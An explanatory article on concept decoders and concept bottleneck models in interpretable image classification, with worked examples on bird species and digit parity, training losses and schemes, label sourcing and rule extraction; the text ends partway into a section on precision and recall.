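# Concept decoders: mapping raw inputs to human-readable concepts for interpretable classification

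## A classifier in two steps: from raw inputs to concepts, from concepts to classes

A concept decoder takes data people cannot interpret directly, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns scores for named properties, such as "white throat" or "striped breast". Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people, use it as the first half of a classifier. The second half computes the class, such as a bird's species, from the scores alone. A person can then read the scores, correct one that looks wrong, or write down the rule that links them to the species. These uses depend on the scores measuring the properties they are named after, which the definition does not guarantee.

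### One photograph, followed through both steps

A colour photograph of a small brown bird, 300 pixels wide and 300 high, reaches a classifier as a list of 270,000 numbers, because a computer stores three intensities (red, green and blue) for every pixel. A birdwatcher would say that the bird has a white throat, a plain breast and a short conical bill. No single number in the list corresponds to any part of that description. Moving the camera slightly to the left would change almost every number but not the description.

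An ordinary image classifier goes from the 270,000 numbers straight to "white-throated sparrow", and none of the quantities it computes on the way has a name. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe the two-step alternative with three sets and two functions:

- X is the set of possible raw inputs. Each is a list of d real numbers; for the photograph, d = 270,000.
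- C is the concept space, the set of possible lists of k concept scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, which gives C = [0,1]^k.
- Y is the set of classes. With r classes, each class is a list of r digits, all 0 except for a 1 in that class's position.
- g: X → C is the concept decoder, which turns a raw input into k scores.
- f: C → Y is the class predictor, which turns the k scores into a class.

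The whole classifier is f(g(x)). Most researchers now call this design a concept bottleneck model, a name from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The k scores are the bottleneck, because f receives information about the input only through them.

Suppose there are four concepts and two candidate species, the white-throated sparrow and the song sparrow, and that f is linear. For each species, f multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the species with the larger total. The numbers here are invented.

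| Concept | Score from g | Weight for white-throated sparrow | Weight for song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| white throat | 0.91 | 2 | −1 |
| striped breast | 0.12 | −2 | 3 |
| cone-shaped bill | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| red wings | 0.03 | −1 | −1 |

The total for the white-throated sparrow is 1.82 − 0.24 + 0.95 − 0.03 = 2.50 and the total for the song sparrow is −0.91 + 0.36 + 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.37, so f returns the white-throated sparrow. The bill has the highest score of the four but doesn't affect the result, since it adds 0.95 to both totals. If g had returned 0.95 for "striped breast", the totals would have been 0.84 and 2.86, and f would have returned the song sparrow.

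Two photographs with the same four scores always get the same class, however different their pixels are. The design therefore assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that bears on the class. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, write this as y ⊥ x | c: once the concepts c are known, the input x adds no further information about the class y. The assumption often fails. If two species agree on all k concepts, no choice of f can tell them apart, and the designer has to add a concept or live with the errors. (In practice, the scores sometimes carry extra information that helps f anyway, a problem known as leakage.)

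Knab and colleagues describe the usual convention for scores: a value near 0 means that the concept is absent, a value near 1 means that it is present, and a value in between can express either uncertainty or partial presence. A clean white throat in deep shadow and a greyish throat in full sun might both score 0.6. The range from 0 to 1 is also a convention. The decoders that Koh and colleagues built for classification first compute an unbounded number for each concept and then convert it to a probability with the logistic function, but in some of their models f takes the unbounded number instead. Methods that extract logical rules round each score to true or false, usually at 0.5.

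### The term and its synonyms

Barbiero and colleagues put "concept decoder" in quotation marks when they introduced g in 2021, in a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference the following year. The name never became standard, even among the people who proposed it. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), the paper that accompanies their software library, calls the same function a classifier.

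Many papers call g a "concept encoder", and others call it a "concept extractor" or "concept predictor". "Concept predictor" can be confusing because, in the traditional notation that Knab and colleagues report, g is the "encoder" and f is the "predictor". They also divide the first step in two. One function turns the image into an embedding, a list of unnamed internal features, and another computes the concept scores from the embedding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar division, with an "encoder" for the first part and a "concept head" for the second. The division is practical because many recent models take the first part from a large pretrained network. In the notation above, g covers both parts.

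A concept decoder turns an image into a short list of scores whose names people chose beforehand, so the name "decoder" makes sense only if one thinks of the pixels as the code. A concept decoder is also unrelated to the decoder of an autoencoder, which most people in machine learning would think of first. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code, and its decoder works in the opposite direction from a concept decoder, rebuilding the input from the code. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, use this sort of decoder to explain a classifier. They train it to turn the activations of one layer of the finished classifier back into a picture. Comparing that picture with the original shows what the layer kept and what it discarded, but the viewer has to put the difference into words.

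### From face attributes to concept bottleneck models

The idea is older than these names. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) determined whether two photographs show the same person by first describing each face. They trained 65 classifiers, each for one describable trait such as "eyeglasses", "rosy cheeks" or "frowning", and applied them to both photographs. A final classifier then compared the two lists of trait scores without using the pixels. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions, this reduced the error rate by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. The trait classifiers' accuracy on new images ranged from 64.5% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether the photograph was in colour.

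Kumar and colleagues also built a version without named traits, in which each score measures how closely one region of a face resembles the same region on one of 60 reference people. It lowered the error rate by about 26%, slightly more than the named traits did, but the comparison is not quite even because it used far more scores. Using both kinds of score together lowered the error rate by about 32%, which suggests that the 65 named traits did not capture everything about faces that was useful for the task.

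In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They started from a published table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and assembled more than 30,000 images of those animals. Attribute detectors can learn from images of other animals, so recognising a new animal requires only a list of its attributes. In today's notation, they learned g from images and took the link from concepts to classes from human knowledge.

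Neural networks trained directly from pixels to classes soon overtook these systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues returned to the two-step design in 2020, using deep networks, and found that it no longer sacrificed much accuracy. On bird photographs, their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 17.5% for a similar network without concepts. On knee X-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs as the concepts, the bottleneck model graded arthritis slightly more accurately than the network without concepts.

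The field has grown quickly since then. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Much of this growth followed a change in where the scores come from. The early systems needed people to mark the concepts in the training data. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, describe the now common substitute. A vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on images together with text, measures how well a phrase like "white throat" fits an image, and this measurement is used as the concept score. This saves a lot of labour, but the scores are less trustworthy. In the paper's example of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, and the score for "tail" is high even when the photograph shows only a cat's face.

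### What a heat map leaves out

A more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which uses colour to mark the pixels that most influenced the output on a copy of the picture. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish such attribution methods, which identify the influential parts of the input, from concept-based methods, which build named concepts into the network.

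For the sparrow, a heat map might highlight the throat. The output could depend on the throat's white color, the absence of stripes there, or the edge between the throat and the breast. The map does not show which, though most people would assume it was the color. Schneider and Vlachos object that highlighting alone gives no insight into how a network processes and encodes its input. Barbiero and colleagues add that scores for individual features do not explain how a network combines those features. For example, the map does not show whether the classification required both a white throat and a plain breast, or whether either would have been enough. With concept scores and a simple f, the weights or an extracted rule can show this.

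People usually compute a heat map for a classifier that is already finished, and the map plays no part in the prediction. In contrast, f computes the class from the concept scores, so replacing a score by hand can change the answer, as it did with the striped breast above.

Heat maps have the advantage of showing location. A reader who sees a score of 0.91 for "white throat" cannot tell whether it came from the throat or from a patch of snow behind the bird. Some concept bottleneck models tie each concept to a region of the image for this reason, but most of those Knab and colleagues list compute their concepts from the whole image.

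### Bird species and digit parity

The bird results above use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. It also includes 312 binary attributes that describe the colour, pattern and shape of parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The attributes are the concepts and the species are the classes, so r = 200.

The value of k varies between papers. For the same 200 species in CUB, Barbiero and colleagues use all 312 attributes, Koh and colleagues use 112, and Kazmierczak and colleagues use 226 concepts. Koh and colleagues also found the annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This removes many mistakes, but the labels then describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A bird photographed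 from behind can still be labeled "white throat" even though its throat isn't visible.

MNIST even/odd is a much simpler task, built on a collection of handwritten digits. The raw input is a small greyscale image, the ten concepts are the digit identities ("is zero", "is one" and so on), and the class is whether the digit is even or odd. Exactly one concept holds for each image, whereas dozens can hold for a bird. People also know a short, certain rule for the classes in advance, which they lack for the 200 bird species. A digit is odd if it is a one, three, five, seven or nine, so anyone can check an explanation extracted from f against this rule.

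In the digit example, the class can be correct even when the concepts are wrong. Suppose g gives a badly written 7 a score of 0.9 for "is one" and 0.1 for "is seven". The class predictor returns "odd", which is correct, but the explanation, "odd because it is a one", is false. Measuring only class accuracy would not reveal this error.

Knab and colleagues report that more than 80% of the papers they surveyed use only images, but the definitions also allow other raw inputs. The input can be the text of a restaurant review, with "overpriced" among the concepts and a positive or negative verdict as the class, or it can be video or a series of sensor readings. Some data need no decoder. Barbiero and colleagues also tested their method on intensive-care records, to predict which patients would recover, and on political indicators for 202 countries, to separate electoral democracies from other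 regimes. The columns of these tables already have names that a doctor or a political scientist understands, so they only rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1 and passed them directly to f.

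## Why logical rules need concepts rather than pixels

Suppose a network that recognises wolves yields the rule "a photograph shows a wolf if and only if it contains snow and a tree". A reader can see from this rule that the network learned to recognise snowy woods, probably because that is where the wolves stood in the training photographs. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, give this rule as an example of how a logical formula can expose a bias in the data. A formula over pixels could pick out exactly the same photographs, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the network relies on snow and trees.

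Logic Explained Networks are class predictors built so that software can extract rules from them after training. They come with one strict requirement: every input must have a description that people understand. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. A rule explains a classification only to a reader who knows what its predicates mean. (A predicate is a named statement about an input that is either true or false, such as "the throat is white".)
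2. A rule applies to many inputs, so each predicate must mean the same thing in all of them.
3. "Pixel 312 is bright" tells the reader nothing about the object in the picture, and what it indicates changes from one picture to the next.
4. The predicates must therefore come from a function that maps each picture to a list of named properties. A concept decoder is such a function.

Most of the doubt attaches to the claim about pixels, and handwritten digits are a convenient place to test it.

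### One digit in 784 predicates

An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, the image amounts to 784 predicates of the form "pixel n is bright". Counting row by row, pixel 312 is the fourth pixel of the twelfth row, near the left edge. A bright pixel there could belong to the arm of a wide 4 or the curve of a badly centred 0, so a reader can't identify the digit from that predicate alone.

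A pixel predicate always refers to the same spot in the image, but what appears there can change. Suppose a 1 is drawn as a vertical line, one pixel wide and twenty pixels high. If the line moves one pixel to the right, twenty bright pixels go dark and twenty dark ones become bright. A rule that requires the original twenty to be bright now fails on all of them, although the digit is still a 1. The predicate "is one" should remain true, provided the decoder recognises the digit in its new position.

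Pixels are hard to use in logical rules when objects move within the frame. If a fixed camera points at a control panel and pixel 312 always shows the warning lamp, then "pixel 312 is bright" means "the warning lamp is on", and a rule could use that readable, stable predicate without a decoder. Photographs of birds have no such pixel, because the bird's position varies from one photograph to the next.

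Concepts also reduce the number of predicates. A truth table has one row for every combination of true and false values, so 784 pixel predicates give 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. MNIST's 70,000 images can fill at most 70,000 of those rows. With the ten digit identities as predicates, the table has 2^10 = 1,024 rows. Only ten of them describe a single digit, with one predicate true and the other nine false, so a person can check all ten by hand.

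The argument is weaker for bird photographs than for digits. Ciravegna and colleagues keep 108 attributes for the CUB bird dataset, which still allow about 3 × 10^32 truth-table rows. Almost all of those rows stay empty because the attribute labels come from a majority vote within each species, so the 200 species can occupy at most 200 rows. A decoder that makes mistakes will spread its outputs over more. Naming the predicates makes a readable rule possible, but it doesn't make the rule short. Ciravegna and colleagues warn that rules become hard to read when there are many input concepts, or when the examples of one class fall into many different rows, so they also train their networks to rely on few concepts.

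### An exact formula already exists

A logician could object that none of this shows a need for concepts, because any yes/no function of black-and-white pixels already has a logical formula that gives the same answer on every possible image. The formula can be built mechanically from the function's truth table. Each row where the answer is yes becomes a list of predicates joined with AND, with "not" before the false ones, and these lists are then joined with OR. The result is called disjunctive normal form. Barbiero and colleagues use this method to turn truth tables over concepts into rules, but it works whatever the columns stand for. It also works for grey pixels, since a computer stores each one as eight binary digits, which turns 784 predicates into 6,272.

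Logical rules over pixels are more expressive than rules over concepts, because a pixel formula can separate any two images that differ, while a concept rule must treat two images alike if they have the same concept values. The only reasons to use a concept decoder are therefore readability and stability. Barbiero and colleagues note that an extracted formula becomes understandable once concept names replace its symbols. In a pixel formula, the symbols could be replaced only with pixel positions.

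A pixel formula might still be short, and research on formal explanations looks for short formulas for one image at a time. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose current values guarantee that the class stays the same, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values can change the class.

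An abductive explanation over pixels is a logical rule, such as "the classifier returns 'seven' for every possible image in which these pixels have these values." Canizales and colleagues object that pixels often lack conceptual meaning and that such guarantees are hard to compute for modern networks. The reader gets something like a heat map with a proof that the highlighted pixels were enough for the classification, but no explanation of what those pixels show.

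### Data with and without names

A classifier needs a decoder if its inputs don't already have usable names. Ciravegna and colleagues describe three arrangements, which they call end-to-end, concept-bottleneck and cascading, and test them on four datasets.

| Dataset | Arrangement | Decoder | Concepts | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (intensive care) | End-to-end | None | 90 patient features | Patient recovers or dies |
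| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Concept-bottleneck | From 28 × 28 pixels | 10 digit identities | Even or odd |
| CUB (bird photographs) | Concept-bottleneck | From photographs | 108 attributes | 200 species |
| V-Dem (political regimes) | Cascading | None | 483 indicators, then 82 indices | Electoral democracy or not |

In the end-to-end arrangement, the concept space is the input space, C = X. MIMIC-II covers 32,536 patients, and the task is to predict their state 28 days after admission. Its columns already have names, but a name such as "blood pressure" isn't a predicate because it can't be true or false. Rescaling the readings to lie between 0 and 1 and cutting them at 0.5 would produce the predicate "blood pressure is in the upper half of the recorded range", but this wouldn't be very useful, since pressure can be dangerous at either extreme. Ciravegna and colleagues split blood pressure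 into five predicates, from "very low" to "very high". For measurements without familiar categories, they suggest comparing each value with a reference, such as the activity of the same gene in a healthy control group. They removed the free-text notes from the records. Although a doctor can read these notes, a network receives them as strings of characters, so they would have needed their own decoder.

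Images require the concept-bottleneck arrangement. For both MNIST and CUB, Ciravegna and colleagues trained a ten-layer neural network as the concept decoder g, and a Logic Explained Network f takes only g's outputs. A rule about a raw image x is therefore a statement about g(x). It can explain why a white throat and a plain breast lead to "white-throated sparrow", but not why the throat scored 0.91. The decoder remains a black box, a network whose workings people can't follow. A rule about intensive-care patients doesn't have this gap, because it starts from the measurements themselves.

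The cascading arrangement stacks several layers of concepts, each with its own rules. On the V-Dem data, which cover 1789 to 2020, one network computes 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 indicators, such as media bias and bans on parties. Another network uses the indices to decide whether a country is an electoral democracy. A reader who doubts the classification can trace it back to the indices and then the indicators, and can correct a value at either level. This requires data with values for every layer, which V-Dem provides. Historians would have to judge whether "media bias" meant the same thing in 1800 as in 2000, but a rule that covers both years assumes that it did.

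### Predicates from the neurons of a finished network

Many existing image classifiers have no concept layer. Instead of training new models with one, researchers have tried to find the named predicates that rules need in what these classifiers already compute. These methods attach names after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model starts with the names and learns to score them.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, do this with a system called VisionLogic. It uses the last layer of neurons before the output, where the network multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight for each class and adds up the results. For each neuron, VisionLogic finds the class to which the neuron typically contributes most. It then collects the correctly classified images of that class in which this neuron contributed more than any other, and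 takes the lowest activation among them as a threshold. At or above the threshold, the neuron's predicate is true. (Networks whose activations can be negative get two predicates per neuron, one for each direction.)

At this stage the predicates have numbers instead of names. To find out what one of them responds to, VisionLogic covers part of an image with random noise and checks whether the predicate turns false. It shrinks the covered region as far as it can, then runs the opposite test, covering everything except that region with noise. People look at the regions found in many images and name what they have in common.

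Some of the resulting predicates are stable. One responds to the beaks of jays, vultures and kites, and another stays true when the experimenters move a fox's ears around the picture. Other predicates are less reliable. One responds to both fox's ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Another responds to a squirrel's tail but turns false when the tail is moved, the same failure as with "pixel 312 is bright". Because nobody chose these meanings in advance, testing each neuron is the only way to discover them. The labels used to train a bottleneck specify the intended meaning beforehand, although the decoder may not learn it.

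VisionLogic needs no concept labels for training and works on networks that people already use, but its rules are less accurate than the network they come from. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the rules extracted from a ResNet-50 network identified the right class 57.83% of the time, compared with 80.86% for the network itself, a loss of about 23 percentage points. The rules agreed with the network on 62.21% of the images. For the rest, nearly four in ten, they chose a different class and so don't explain the network's decision. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model lost only 2.4 percentage points on bird species. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Koh and colleagues did not round their scores to true or false, but the gap is large.

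Geng and colleagues report a more favourable result for another network, ConvNet. Counting only the images that the rules can cover raises the rules' accuracy from 67.30% to 80.33%, and the right class is among their top five predictions more often than among the network's. However, the network's score includes every image, and identifying the covered images requires knowing the right answer. A fair comparison would test the network on the same subset.

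VisionLogic's rules are also looser than the name suggests. An exact formula that joins every pattern seen in a class's training images with OR fits new images poorly, so VisionLogic instead ranks each class's predicates by how often they occur and chooses the class whose ranking best suits the image. For ResNet-50, an image makes 9.49 predicates true on average, few enough for a person to read, but the description of a whole class contains 567 of the 1,944 usable predicates. For Swin, a transformer, it contains about 1,227 of 1,460, or 84%. A description that includes so many of the available predicates excludes very little, even if every predicate is perfectly named.

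### Predicates from directions in a network

Canizales and colleagues look for concepts in directions instead of single neurons. An image's embedding (the classifier's internal features) is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a widely used hypothesis is that a concept such as "harbour" corresponds to a direction in this space, called a concept vector. To find this vector without labelled images, they write captions that mention a harbour, pass them through CLIP's text encoder, and average the results. They fit a linear map on ordinary training images to translate between the classifier's embeddings and CLIP's. The cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and the concept vector measures how strongly the concept is present.

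The next step applies the abductive and contrastive definitions to concepts instead of pixels. To erase a concept, the method sets the concept's strength to zero while changing the embedding as little as possible. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the class when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the class. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient to preserve the class. Since a harbour isn't a ship, this explanation exposes a reliance on background, as the wolf rule does.

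The method only examines the classifier, so its accuracy doesn't change, and people can choose the vocabulary freely. But a vocabulary of 300 concepts has about 2 × 10^90 subsets, too many to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the class away from the original one, which reduces each check to a single run of the network. When they tested this assumption by restoring random concepts to sets already found sufficient, the class stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the classifier and the kind of image. So the sets in abductive explanations are usually sufficient, though the definition suggests they always are. Canizales and colleagues prove that minimal contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption.

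An image can also have a great many explanations. In one set of satellite images, showing lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture, each image had more than 10,000 abductive explanations on average. In most of the cases studied, ten or fewer explanations together covered all the images, which makes the output manageable. Some of the most widely shared explanations are strange. One for ships combines "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and one for annual crops consists of "fairy" alone. Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. But the vector called "sausage" may instead measure something other than sausages, and the explanation alone doesn't show which is true.

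The most important difference from a bottleneck is that the erasure method Canizales and colleagues propose leaves unchanged any part of the embedding that lies outside all the concept directions. If the classifier still predicts "ship" when every concept except "harbour" has been erased, this unnamed remainder may be partly responsible. Another method they tried, SPLiCE, is closer to a bottleneck because it rebuilds the embedding from the named concepts alone. On the VGG19 networks, this often changed the predicted class before they had erased anything, and they dropped SPLiCE for those networks. The vocabulary evidently missed something the classifier was using. A bottleneck's class predictor has no unnamed remainder to use, but it needs training, and any information missing from the concept scores can reduce its accuracy.

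## Training a concept decoder on labelled concepts

The most direct way to tie a decoder's outputs to named concepts is to train it on labelled examples. People label each training photograph with the concepts it contains. Training adjusts the decoder until its scores match these labels, so the decoder depends heavily on them.

### From pixels to scores

An image network first reduces the pixels to an embedding, or feature vector, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each of k output units, one per concept, then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. This sum is the concept's logit and can be any number. The sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps each logit z to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90 and a logit of −1.4 becomes 0.20.

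Koh and colleagues point out that almost any image classifier can supply these parts once one of its layers is resized to k units and trained on the concept labels. For the knee X-rays, they took ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained to classify everyday photographs, retrained its last 12 convolutional layers and added a layer with ten outputs. For the birds, they retrained a larger pretrained network, Inception-v3. Pretraining matters because CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, very few for training a network from random weights.

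The loss function gives each unit its meaning by comparing the unit's output with the labels for a single concept, such as "white throat" for the first unit and "striped breast" for the second. Nothing in the architecture itself assigns these concepts to the units.

### The loss, worked once

The usual loss for each concept is binary cross-entropy, −[c ln s + (1 − c) ln(1 − s)], where s is the decoder's score and the label c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. This equals −ln s for a present concept and −ln(1 − s) for an absent one. The loss for a photograph is the sum over its concepts.

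| Concept | Score | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| white throat | 0.9 | 1 | −ln 0.9 = 0.1054 |
| striped breast | 0.2 | 0 | −ln 0.8 = 0.2231 |
| red wings | 0.6 | 0 | −ln 0.4 = 0.9163 |
| Total | | | 1.2448, or about 1.245 |

The "red wings" concept, the only one on the wrong side of 0.5, accounts for almost three quarters of the total loss. A confident mistake adds far more, such as 4.6 for a score of 0.99 on an absent concept. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a sigmoid and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the score minus the label, here −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. This photograph therefore pushes the logit for "red wings" down six times as hard as it pushes the logit for "white throat" up.

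When concepts are rare, a decoder can greatly lower its loss by giving everything a low score. In the CUB labels that Koh and colleagues used, a concept was absent about nine times for every time it was present, so they gave the rarer positive labels more weight. This raises the scores. If a positive label counts nine times as much as a negative one, the score that minimises the loss for a concept with an even chance of being present is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The scores still rank photographs correctly, but they need to be corrected for the weights before they can be read as probabilities.

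Koh and colleagues used a different loss for the knee X-rays because the concepts there are grades of severity. They minimised the squared difference between the predicted and recorded grades, and the outputs aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

### Three ways to train g and f

Koh and colleagues compared three schemes for training the class predictor f. The schemes differ in what f receives during training and in whether the class labels influence g.

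| Scheme | What g learns from | What f receives in training | What f receives in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels | g's outputs |
| Sequential | Concept labels, before f starts | g's outputs | g's outputs |
| Joint | Concept and class labels, together with f | g's outputs, which change as g learns | g's outputs |

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that, under the independent scheme, f is trained on true concept values but afterwards receives estimated probabilities. An f trained only on exact ones and zeros may then receive 0.6 for "white throat", or a wrong value. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the scheme's tendency to classify less accurately to this mismatch, but also states that the scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, since f learns how the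 species depends on the true concept labels.

Sequential training lets f adapt to g's weaknesses. If g often misses striped breasts, f can learn to give that score less weight. But the scores that f learns from usually come from photographs that g was trained on, where g is more accurate than it will be on new ones, so f may still give the scores too much weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the mismatch disappears.

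Joint training minimises the class loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As λ grows very large, the class labels stop influencing g and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value that gave the best class accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The concept loss for the birds has more weight than 0.01 suggests, because it is a sum over 112 concepts. Joint training can also change g's scores to improve f's predictions, including in ways unrelated to the concepts.

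### What the three schemes achieved in 2020

Koh and colleagues' results for both tasks are below. "Standard" is the same network trained without concept labels. Its concept errors were measured with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each concept from the trained network's internal features.

| Model | Birds: species error | Birds: concept error | Knees: grade error | Knees: concept error |
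|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

The knee columns give root mean square errors. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, so an error of 0.418 means the predictions typically miss by less than half a grade. Koh and colleagues rescaled the concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 in the last column.

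Independent and sequential models train g in the same way, so their concept errors differ only by chance. Training f on g's outputs helped slightly on the knee data and not at all on the bird data. Joint training made a clear difference only on the bird data, where it lowered the species error by about four percentage points. More than half of this advantage depended on giving f logits rather than probabilities. With probabilities, the joint model's species error rose to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid makes the combined model harder to train.

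They also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task but didn't have to classify through them. It had the lowest species error, 16.2%, which suggests that concept labels help training even without a bottleneck. Comparing the joint model with the standard one, which was trained without those labels, therefore understates how much the bottleneck increases error. On the birds, the joint model's error was 2.4 points higher than the standard model's but 3.7 points higher than that of the network trained with the same labels.

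Training on concepts can also make a classifier less dependent on image backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's species error rose to 62.7%, while the three bottleneck models had errors between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so g was trained on it against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Shuffling the backgrounds still affected g, which got about 7% of the concept scores wrong, twice as many as before.

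Not every study has found a small gap between bottleneck and standard models. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained four basic bottleneck models on CUB, combining joint or independent training with soft scores or scores rounded to 0 or 1. Their network without concepts identified 91.9% of the birds, but the four bottleneck models identified only 63.9% to 70.8%. All four had a concept accuracy of 95.6%, not far below the figures from 2020. The loss of more than 20 points suggests that the close result of 2020 depended partly on the network and training recipe used then.

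### Where the labels come from

CUB's creators had crowdworkers fill in every attribute for every photograph, about 3.7 million answers. According to Koh and colleagues, each answer came from one person who was not a bird expert. Some attributes are also nearly synonymous, so one worker might call a belly red where another would choose "rufous", a reddish brown.

Almost nobody trains on the raw answers. Barbiero and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, take a majority vote within each species, counting an attribute as present if workers marked it in at least half of the species' photographs. They then keep only the attributes counted as present in at least ten species.

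Barbiero and colleagues mention all 312 attributes when they describe the dataset, but they kept only the 108 that remained after these steps. Koh and colleagues kept 112, even though their threshold was stricter (more than half of the photographs instead of at least half). The two groups may have counted over different sets of photographs.

This reduces millions of answers to a table with 200 rows and about 110 columns, and assumes that all birds of a species look alike. Koh and colleagues mention that this assumption fails for hidden body parts and for species whose males and females, or adults and young, look different. A male red-winged blackbird is black and the female is streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the decoder learns from photographs of brown females labelled "black". With species-level labels, it is also unclear whether g learns the attribute or only recognises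 the species.

Radiologists labelled the X-rays knee by knee, but their labels also contain assumptions. The study that collected the X-rays assessed most of the findings only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zero for everyone else. These labels therefore come from the diagnosis that the concepts are supposed to help predict. This made the two mildest grades almost impossible to tell apart by their concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged them.

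They also dropped eight findings, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. These findings had too few positive examples to learn from, and including them made the arthritis grades less accurate. Both datasets therefore lose their rare concepts before training, although a rare sign may be the one a doctor or birdwatcher most wants a decoder to detect.

### Two decoders, five years apart

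Barbiero and colleagues' 2021 decoder is a ResNet10, a ten-layer network trained from random weights using only the task's own training data. It learns one set of features to predict all the concepts.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a study of how people work with such models. They froze the weights of their image network, the vision half of CLIP, and trained one support vector machine per concept on top of it. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points, here the feature vectors of photographs with and without the concept, using the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Its output grows with the distance from the boundary. They map this output into the range from −1 to 1, so adding 1 and halving the result would give the usual scale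 of 0 to 1.

They needed only six concepts because their task was to tell apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. They trained the six machines on 4,745 photographs of other species, with 28,470 concept labels in total. The decoder then had to recognise a striped breast on species it had never trained on, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising which species have one.

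The class predictor f was trained independently on the true concept labels of 51 photographs. Because these labels were set by species, all 25 Le Conte's sparrows had one list of six values and all 26 Savannah sparrows had another. This left only two distinct training examples, too few to show which of the six concepts was the most reliable. The complete model identified the right sparrow in 81.4% of the test photographs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

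The frozen design takes little compute to train, and a designer can add a seventh concept without changing the other six. But it can't detect anything that CLIP's features leave out. If the features don't record the difference between a buff breast and a white one, no boundary can recover it, whereas a network trained from the pixels can in principle learn the difference, given enough labels.

The published figures don't show which design is better. Barbiero and colleagues report that the same ResNet10, trained to predict all 200 species directly from photographs, was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the larger, pretrained network that Koh and colleagues used. A smaller network without pretraining is unlikely to be that much better, so differences in how the two groups divided and scored the data probably explain much of the gap.

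### Measuring whether the scores are right

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test photographs show a striped breast. A decoder that always says "no" is right about the other 950, which gives it an accuracy of 95% for a concept it can't detect at all. Several other measures expose it:

- Recall is the share of photographs with the concept that the decoder finds. Here it is 0 out of 50.
- Precision is the share of the decoder's "yes" answers that are correct. A decoder that never says "yes" has none to count.
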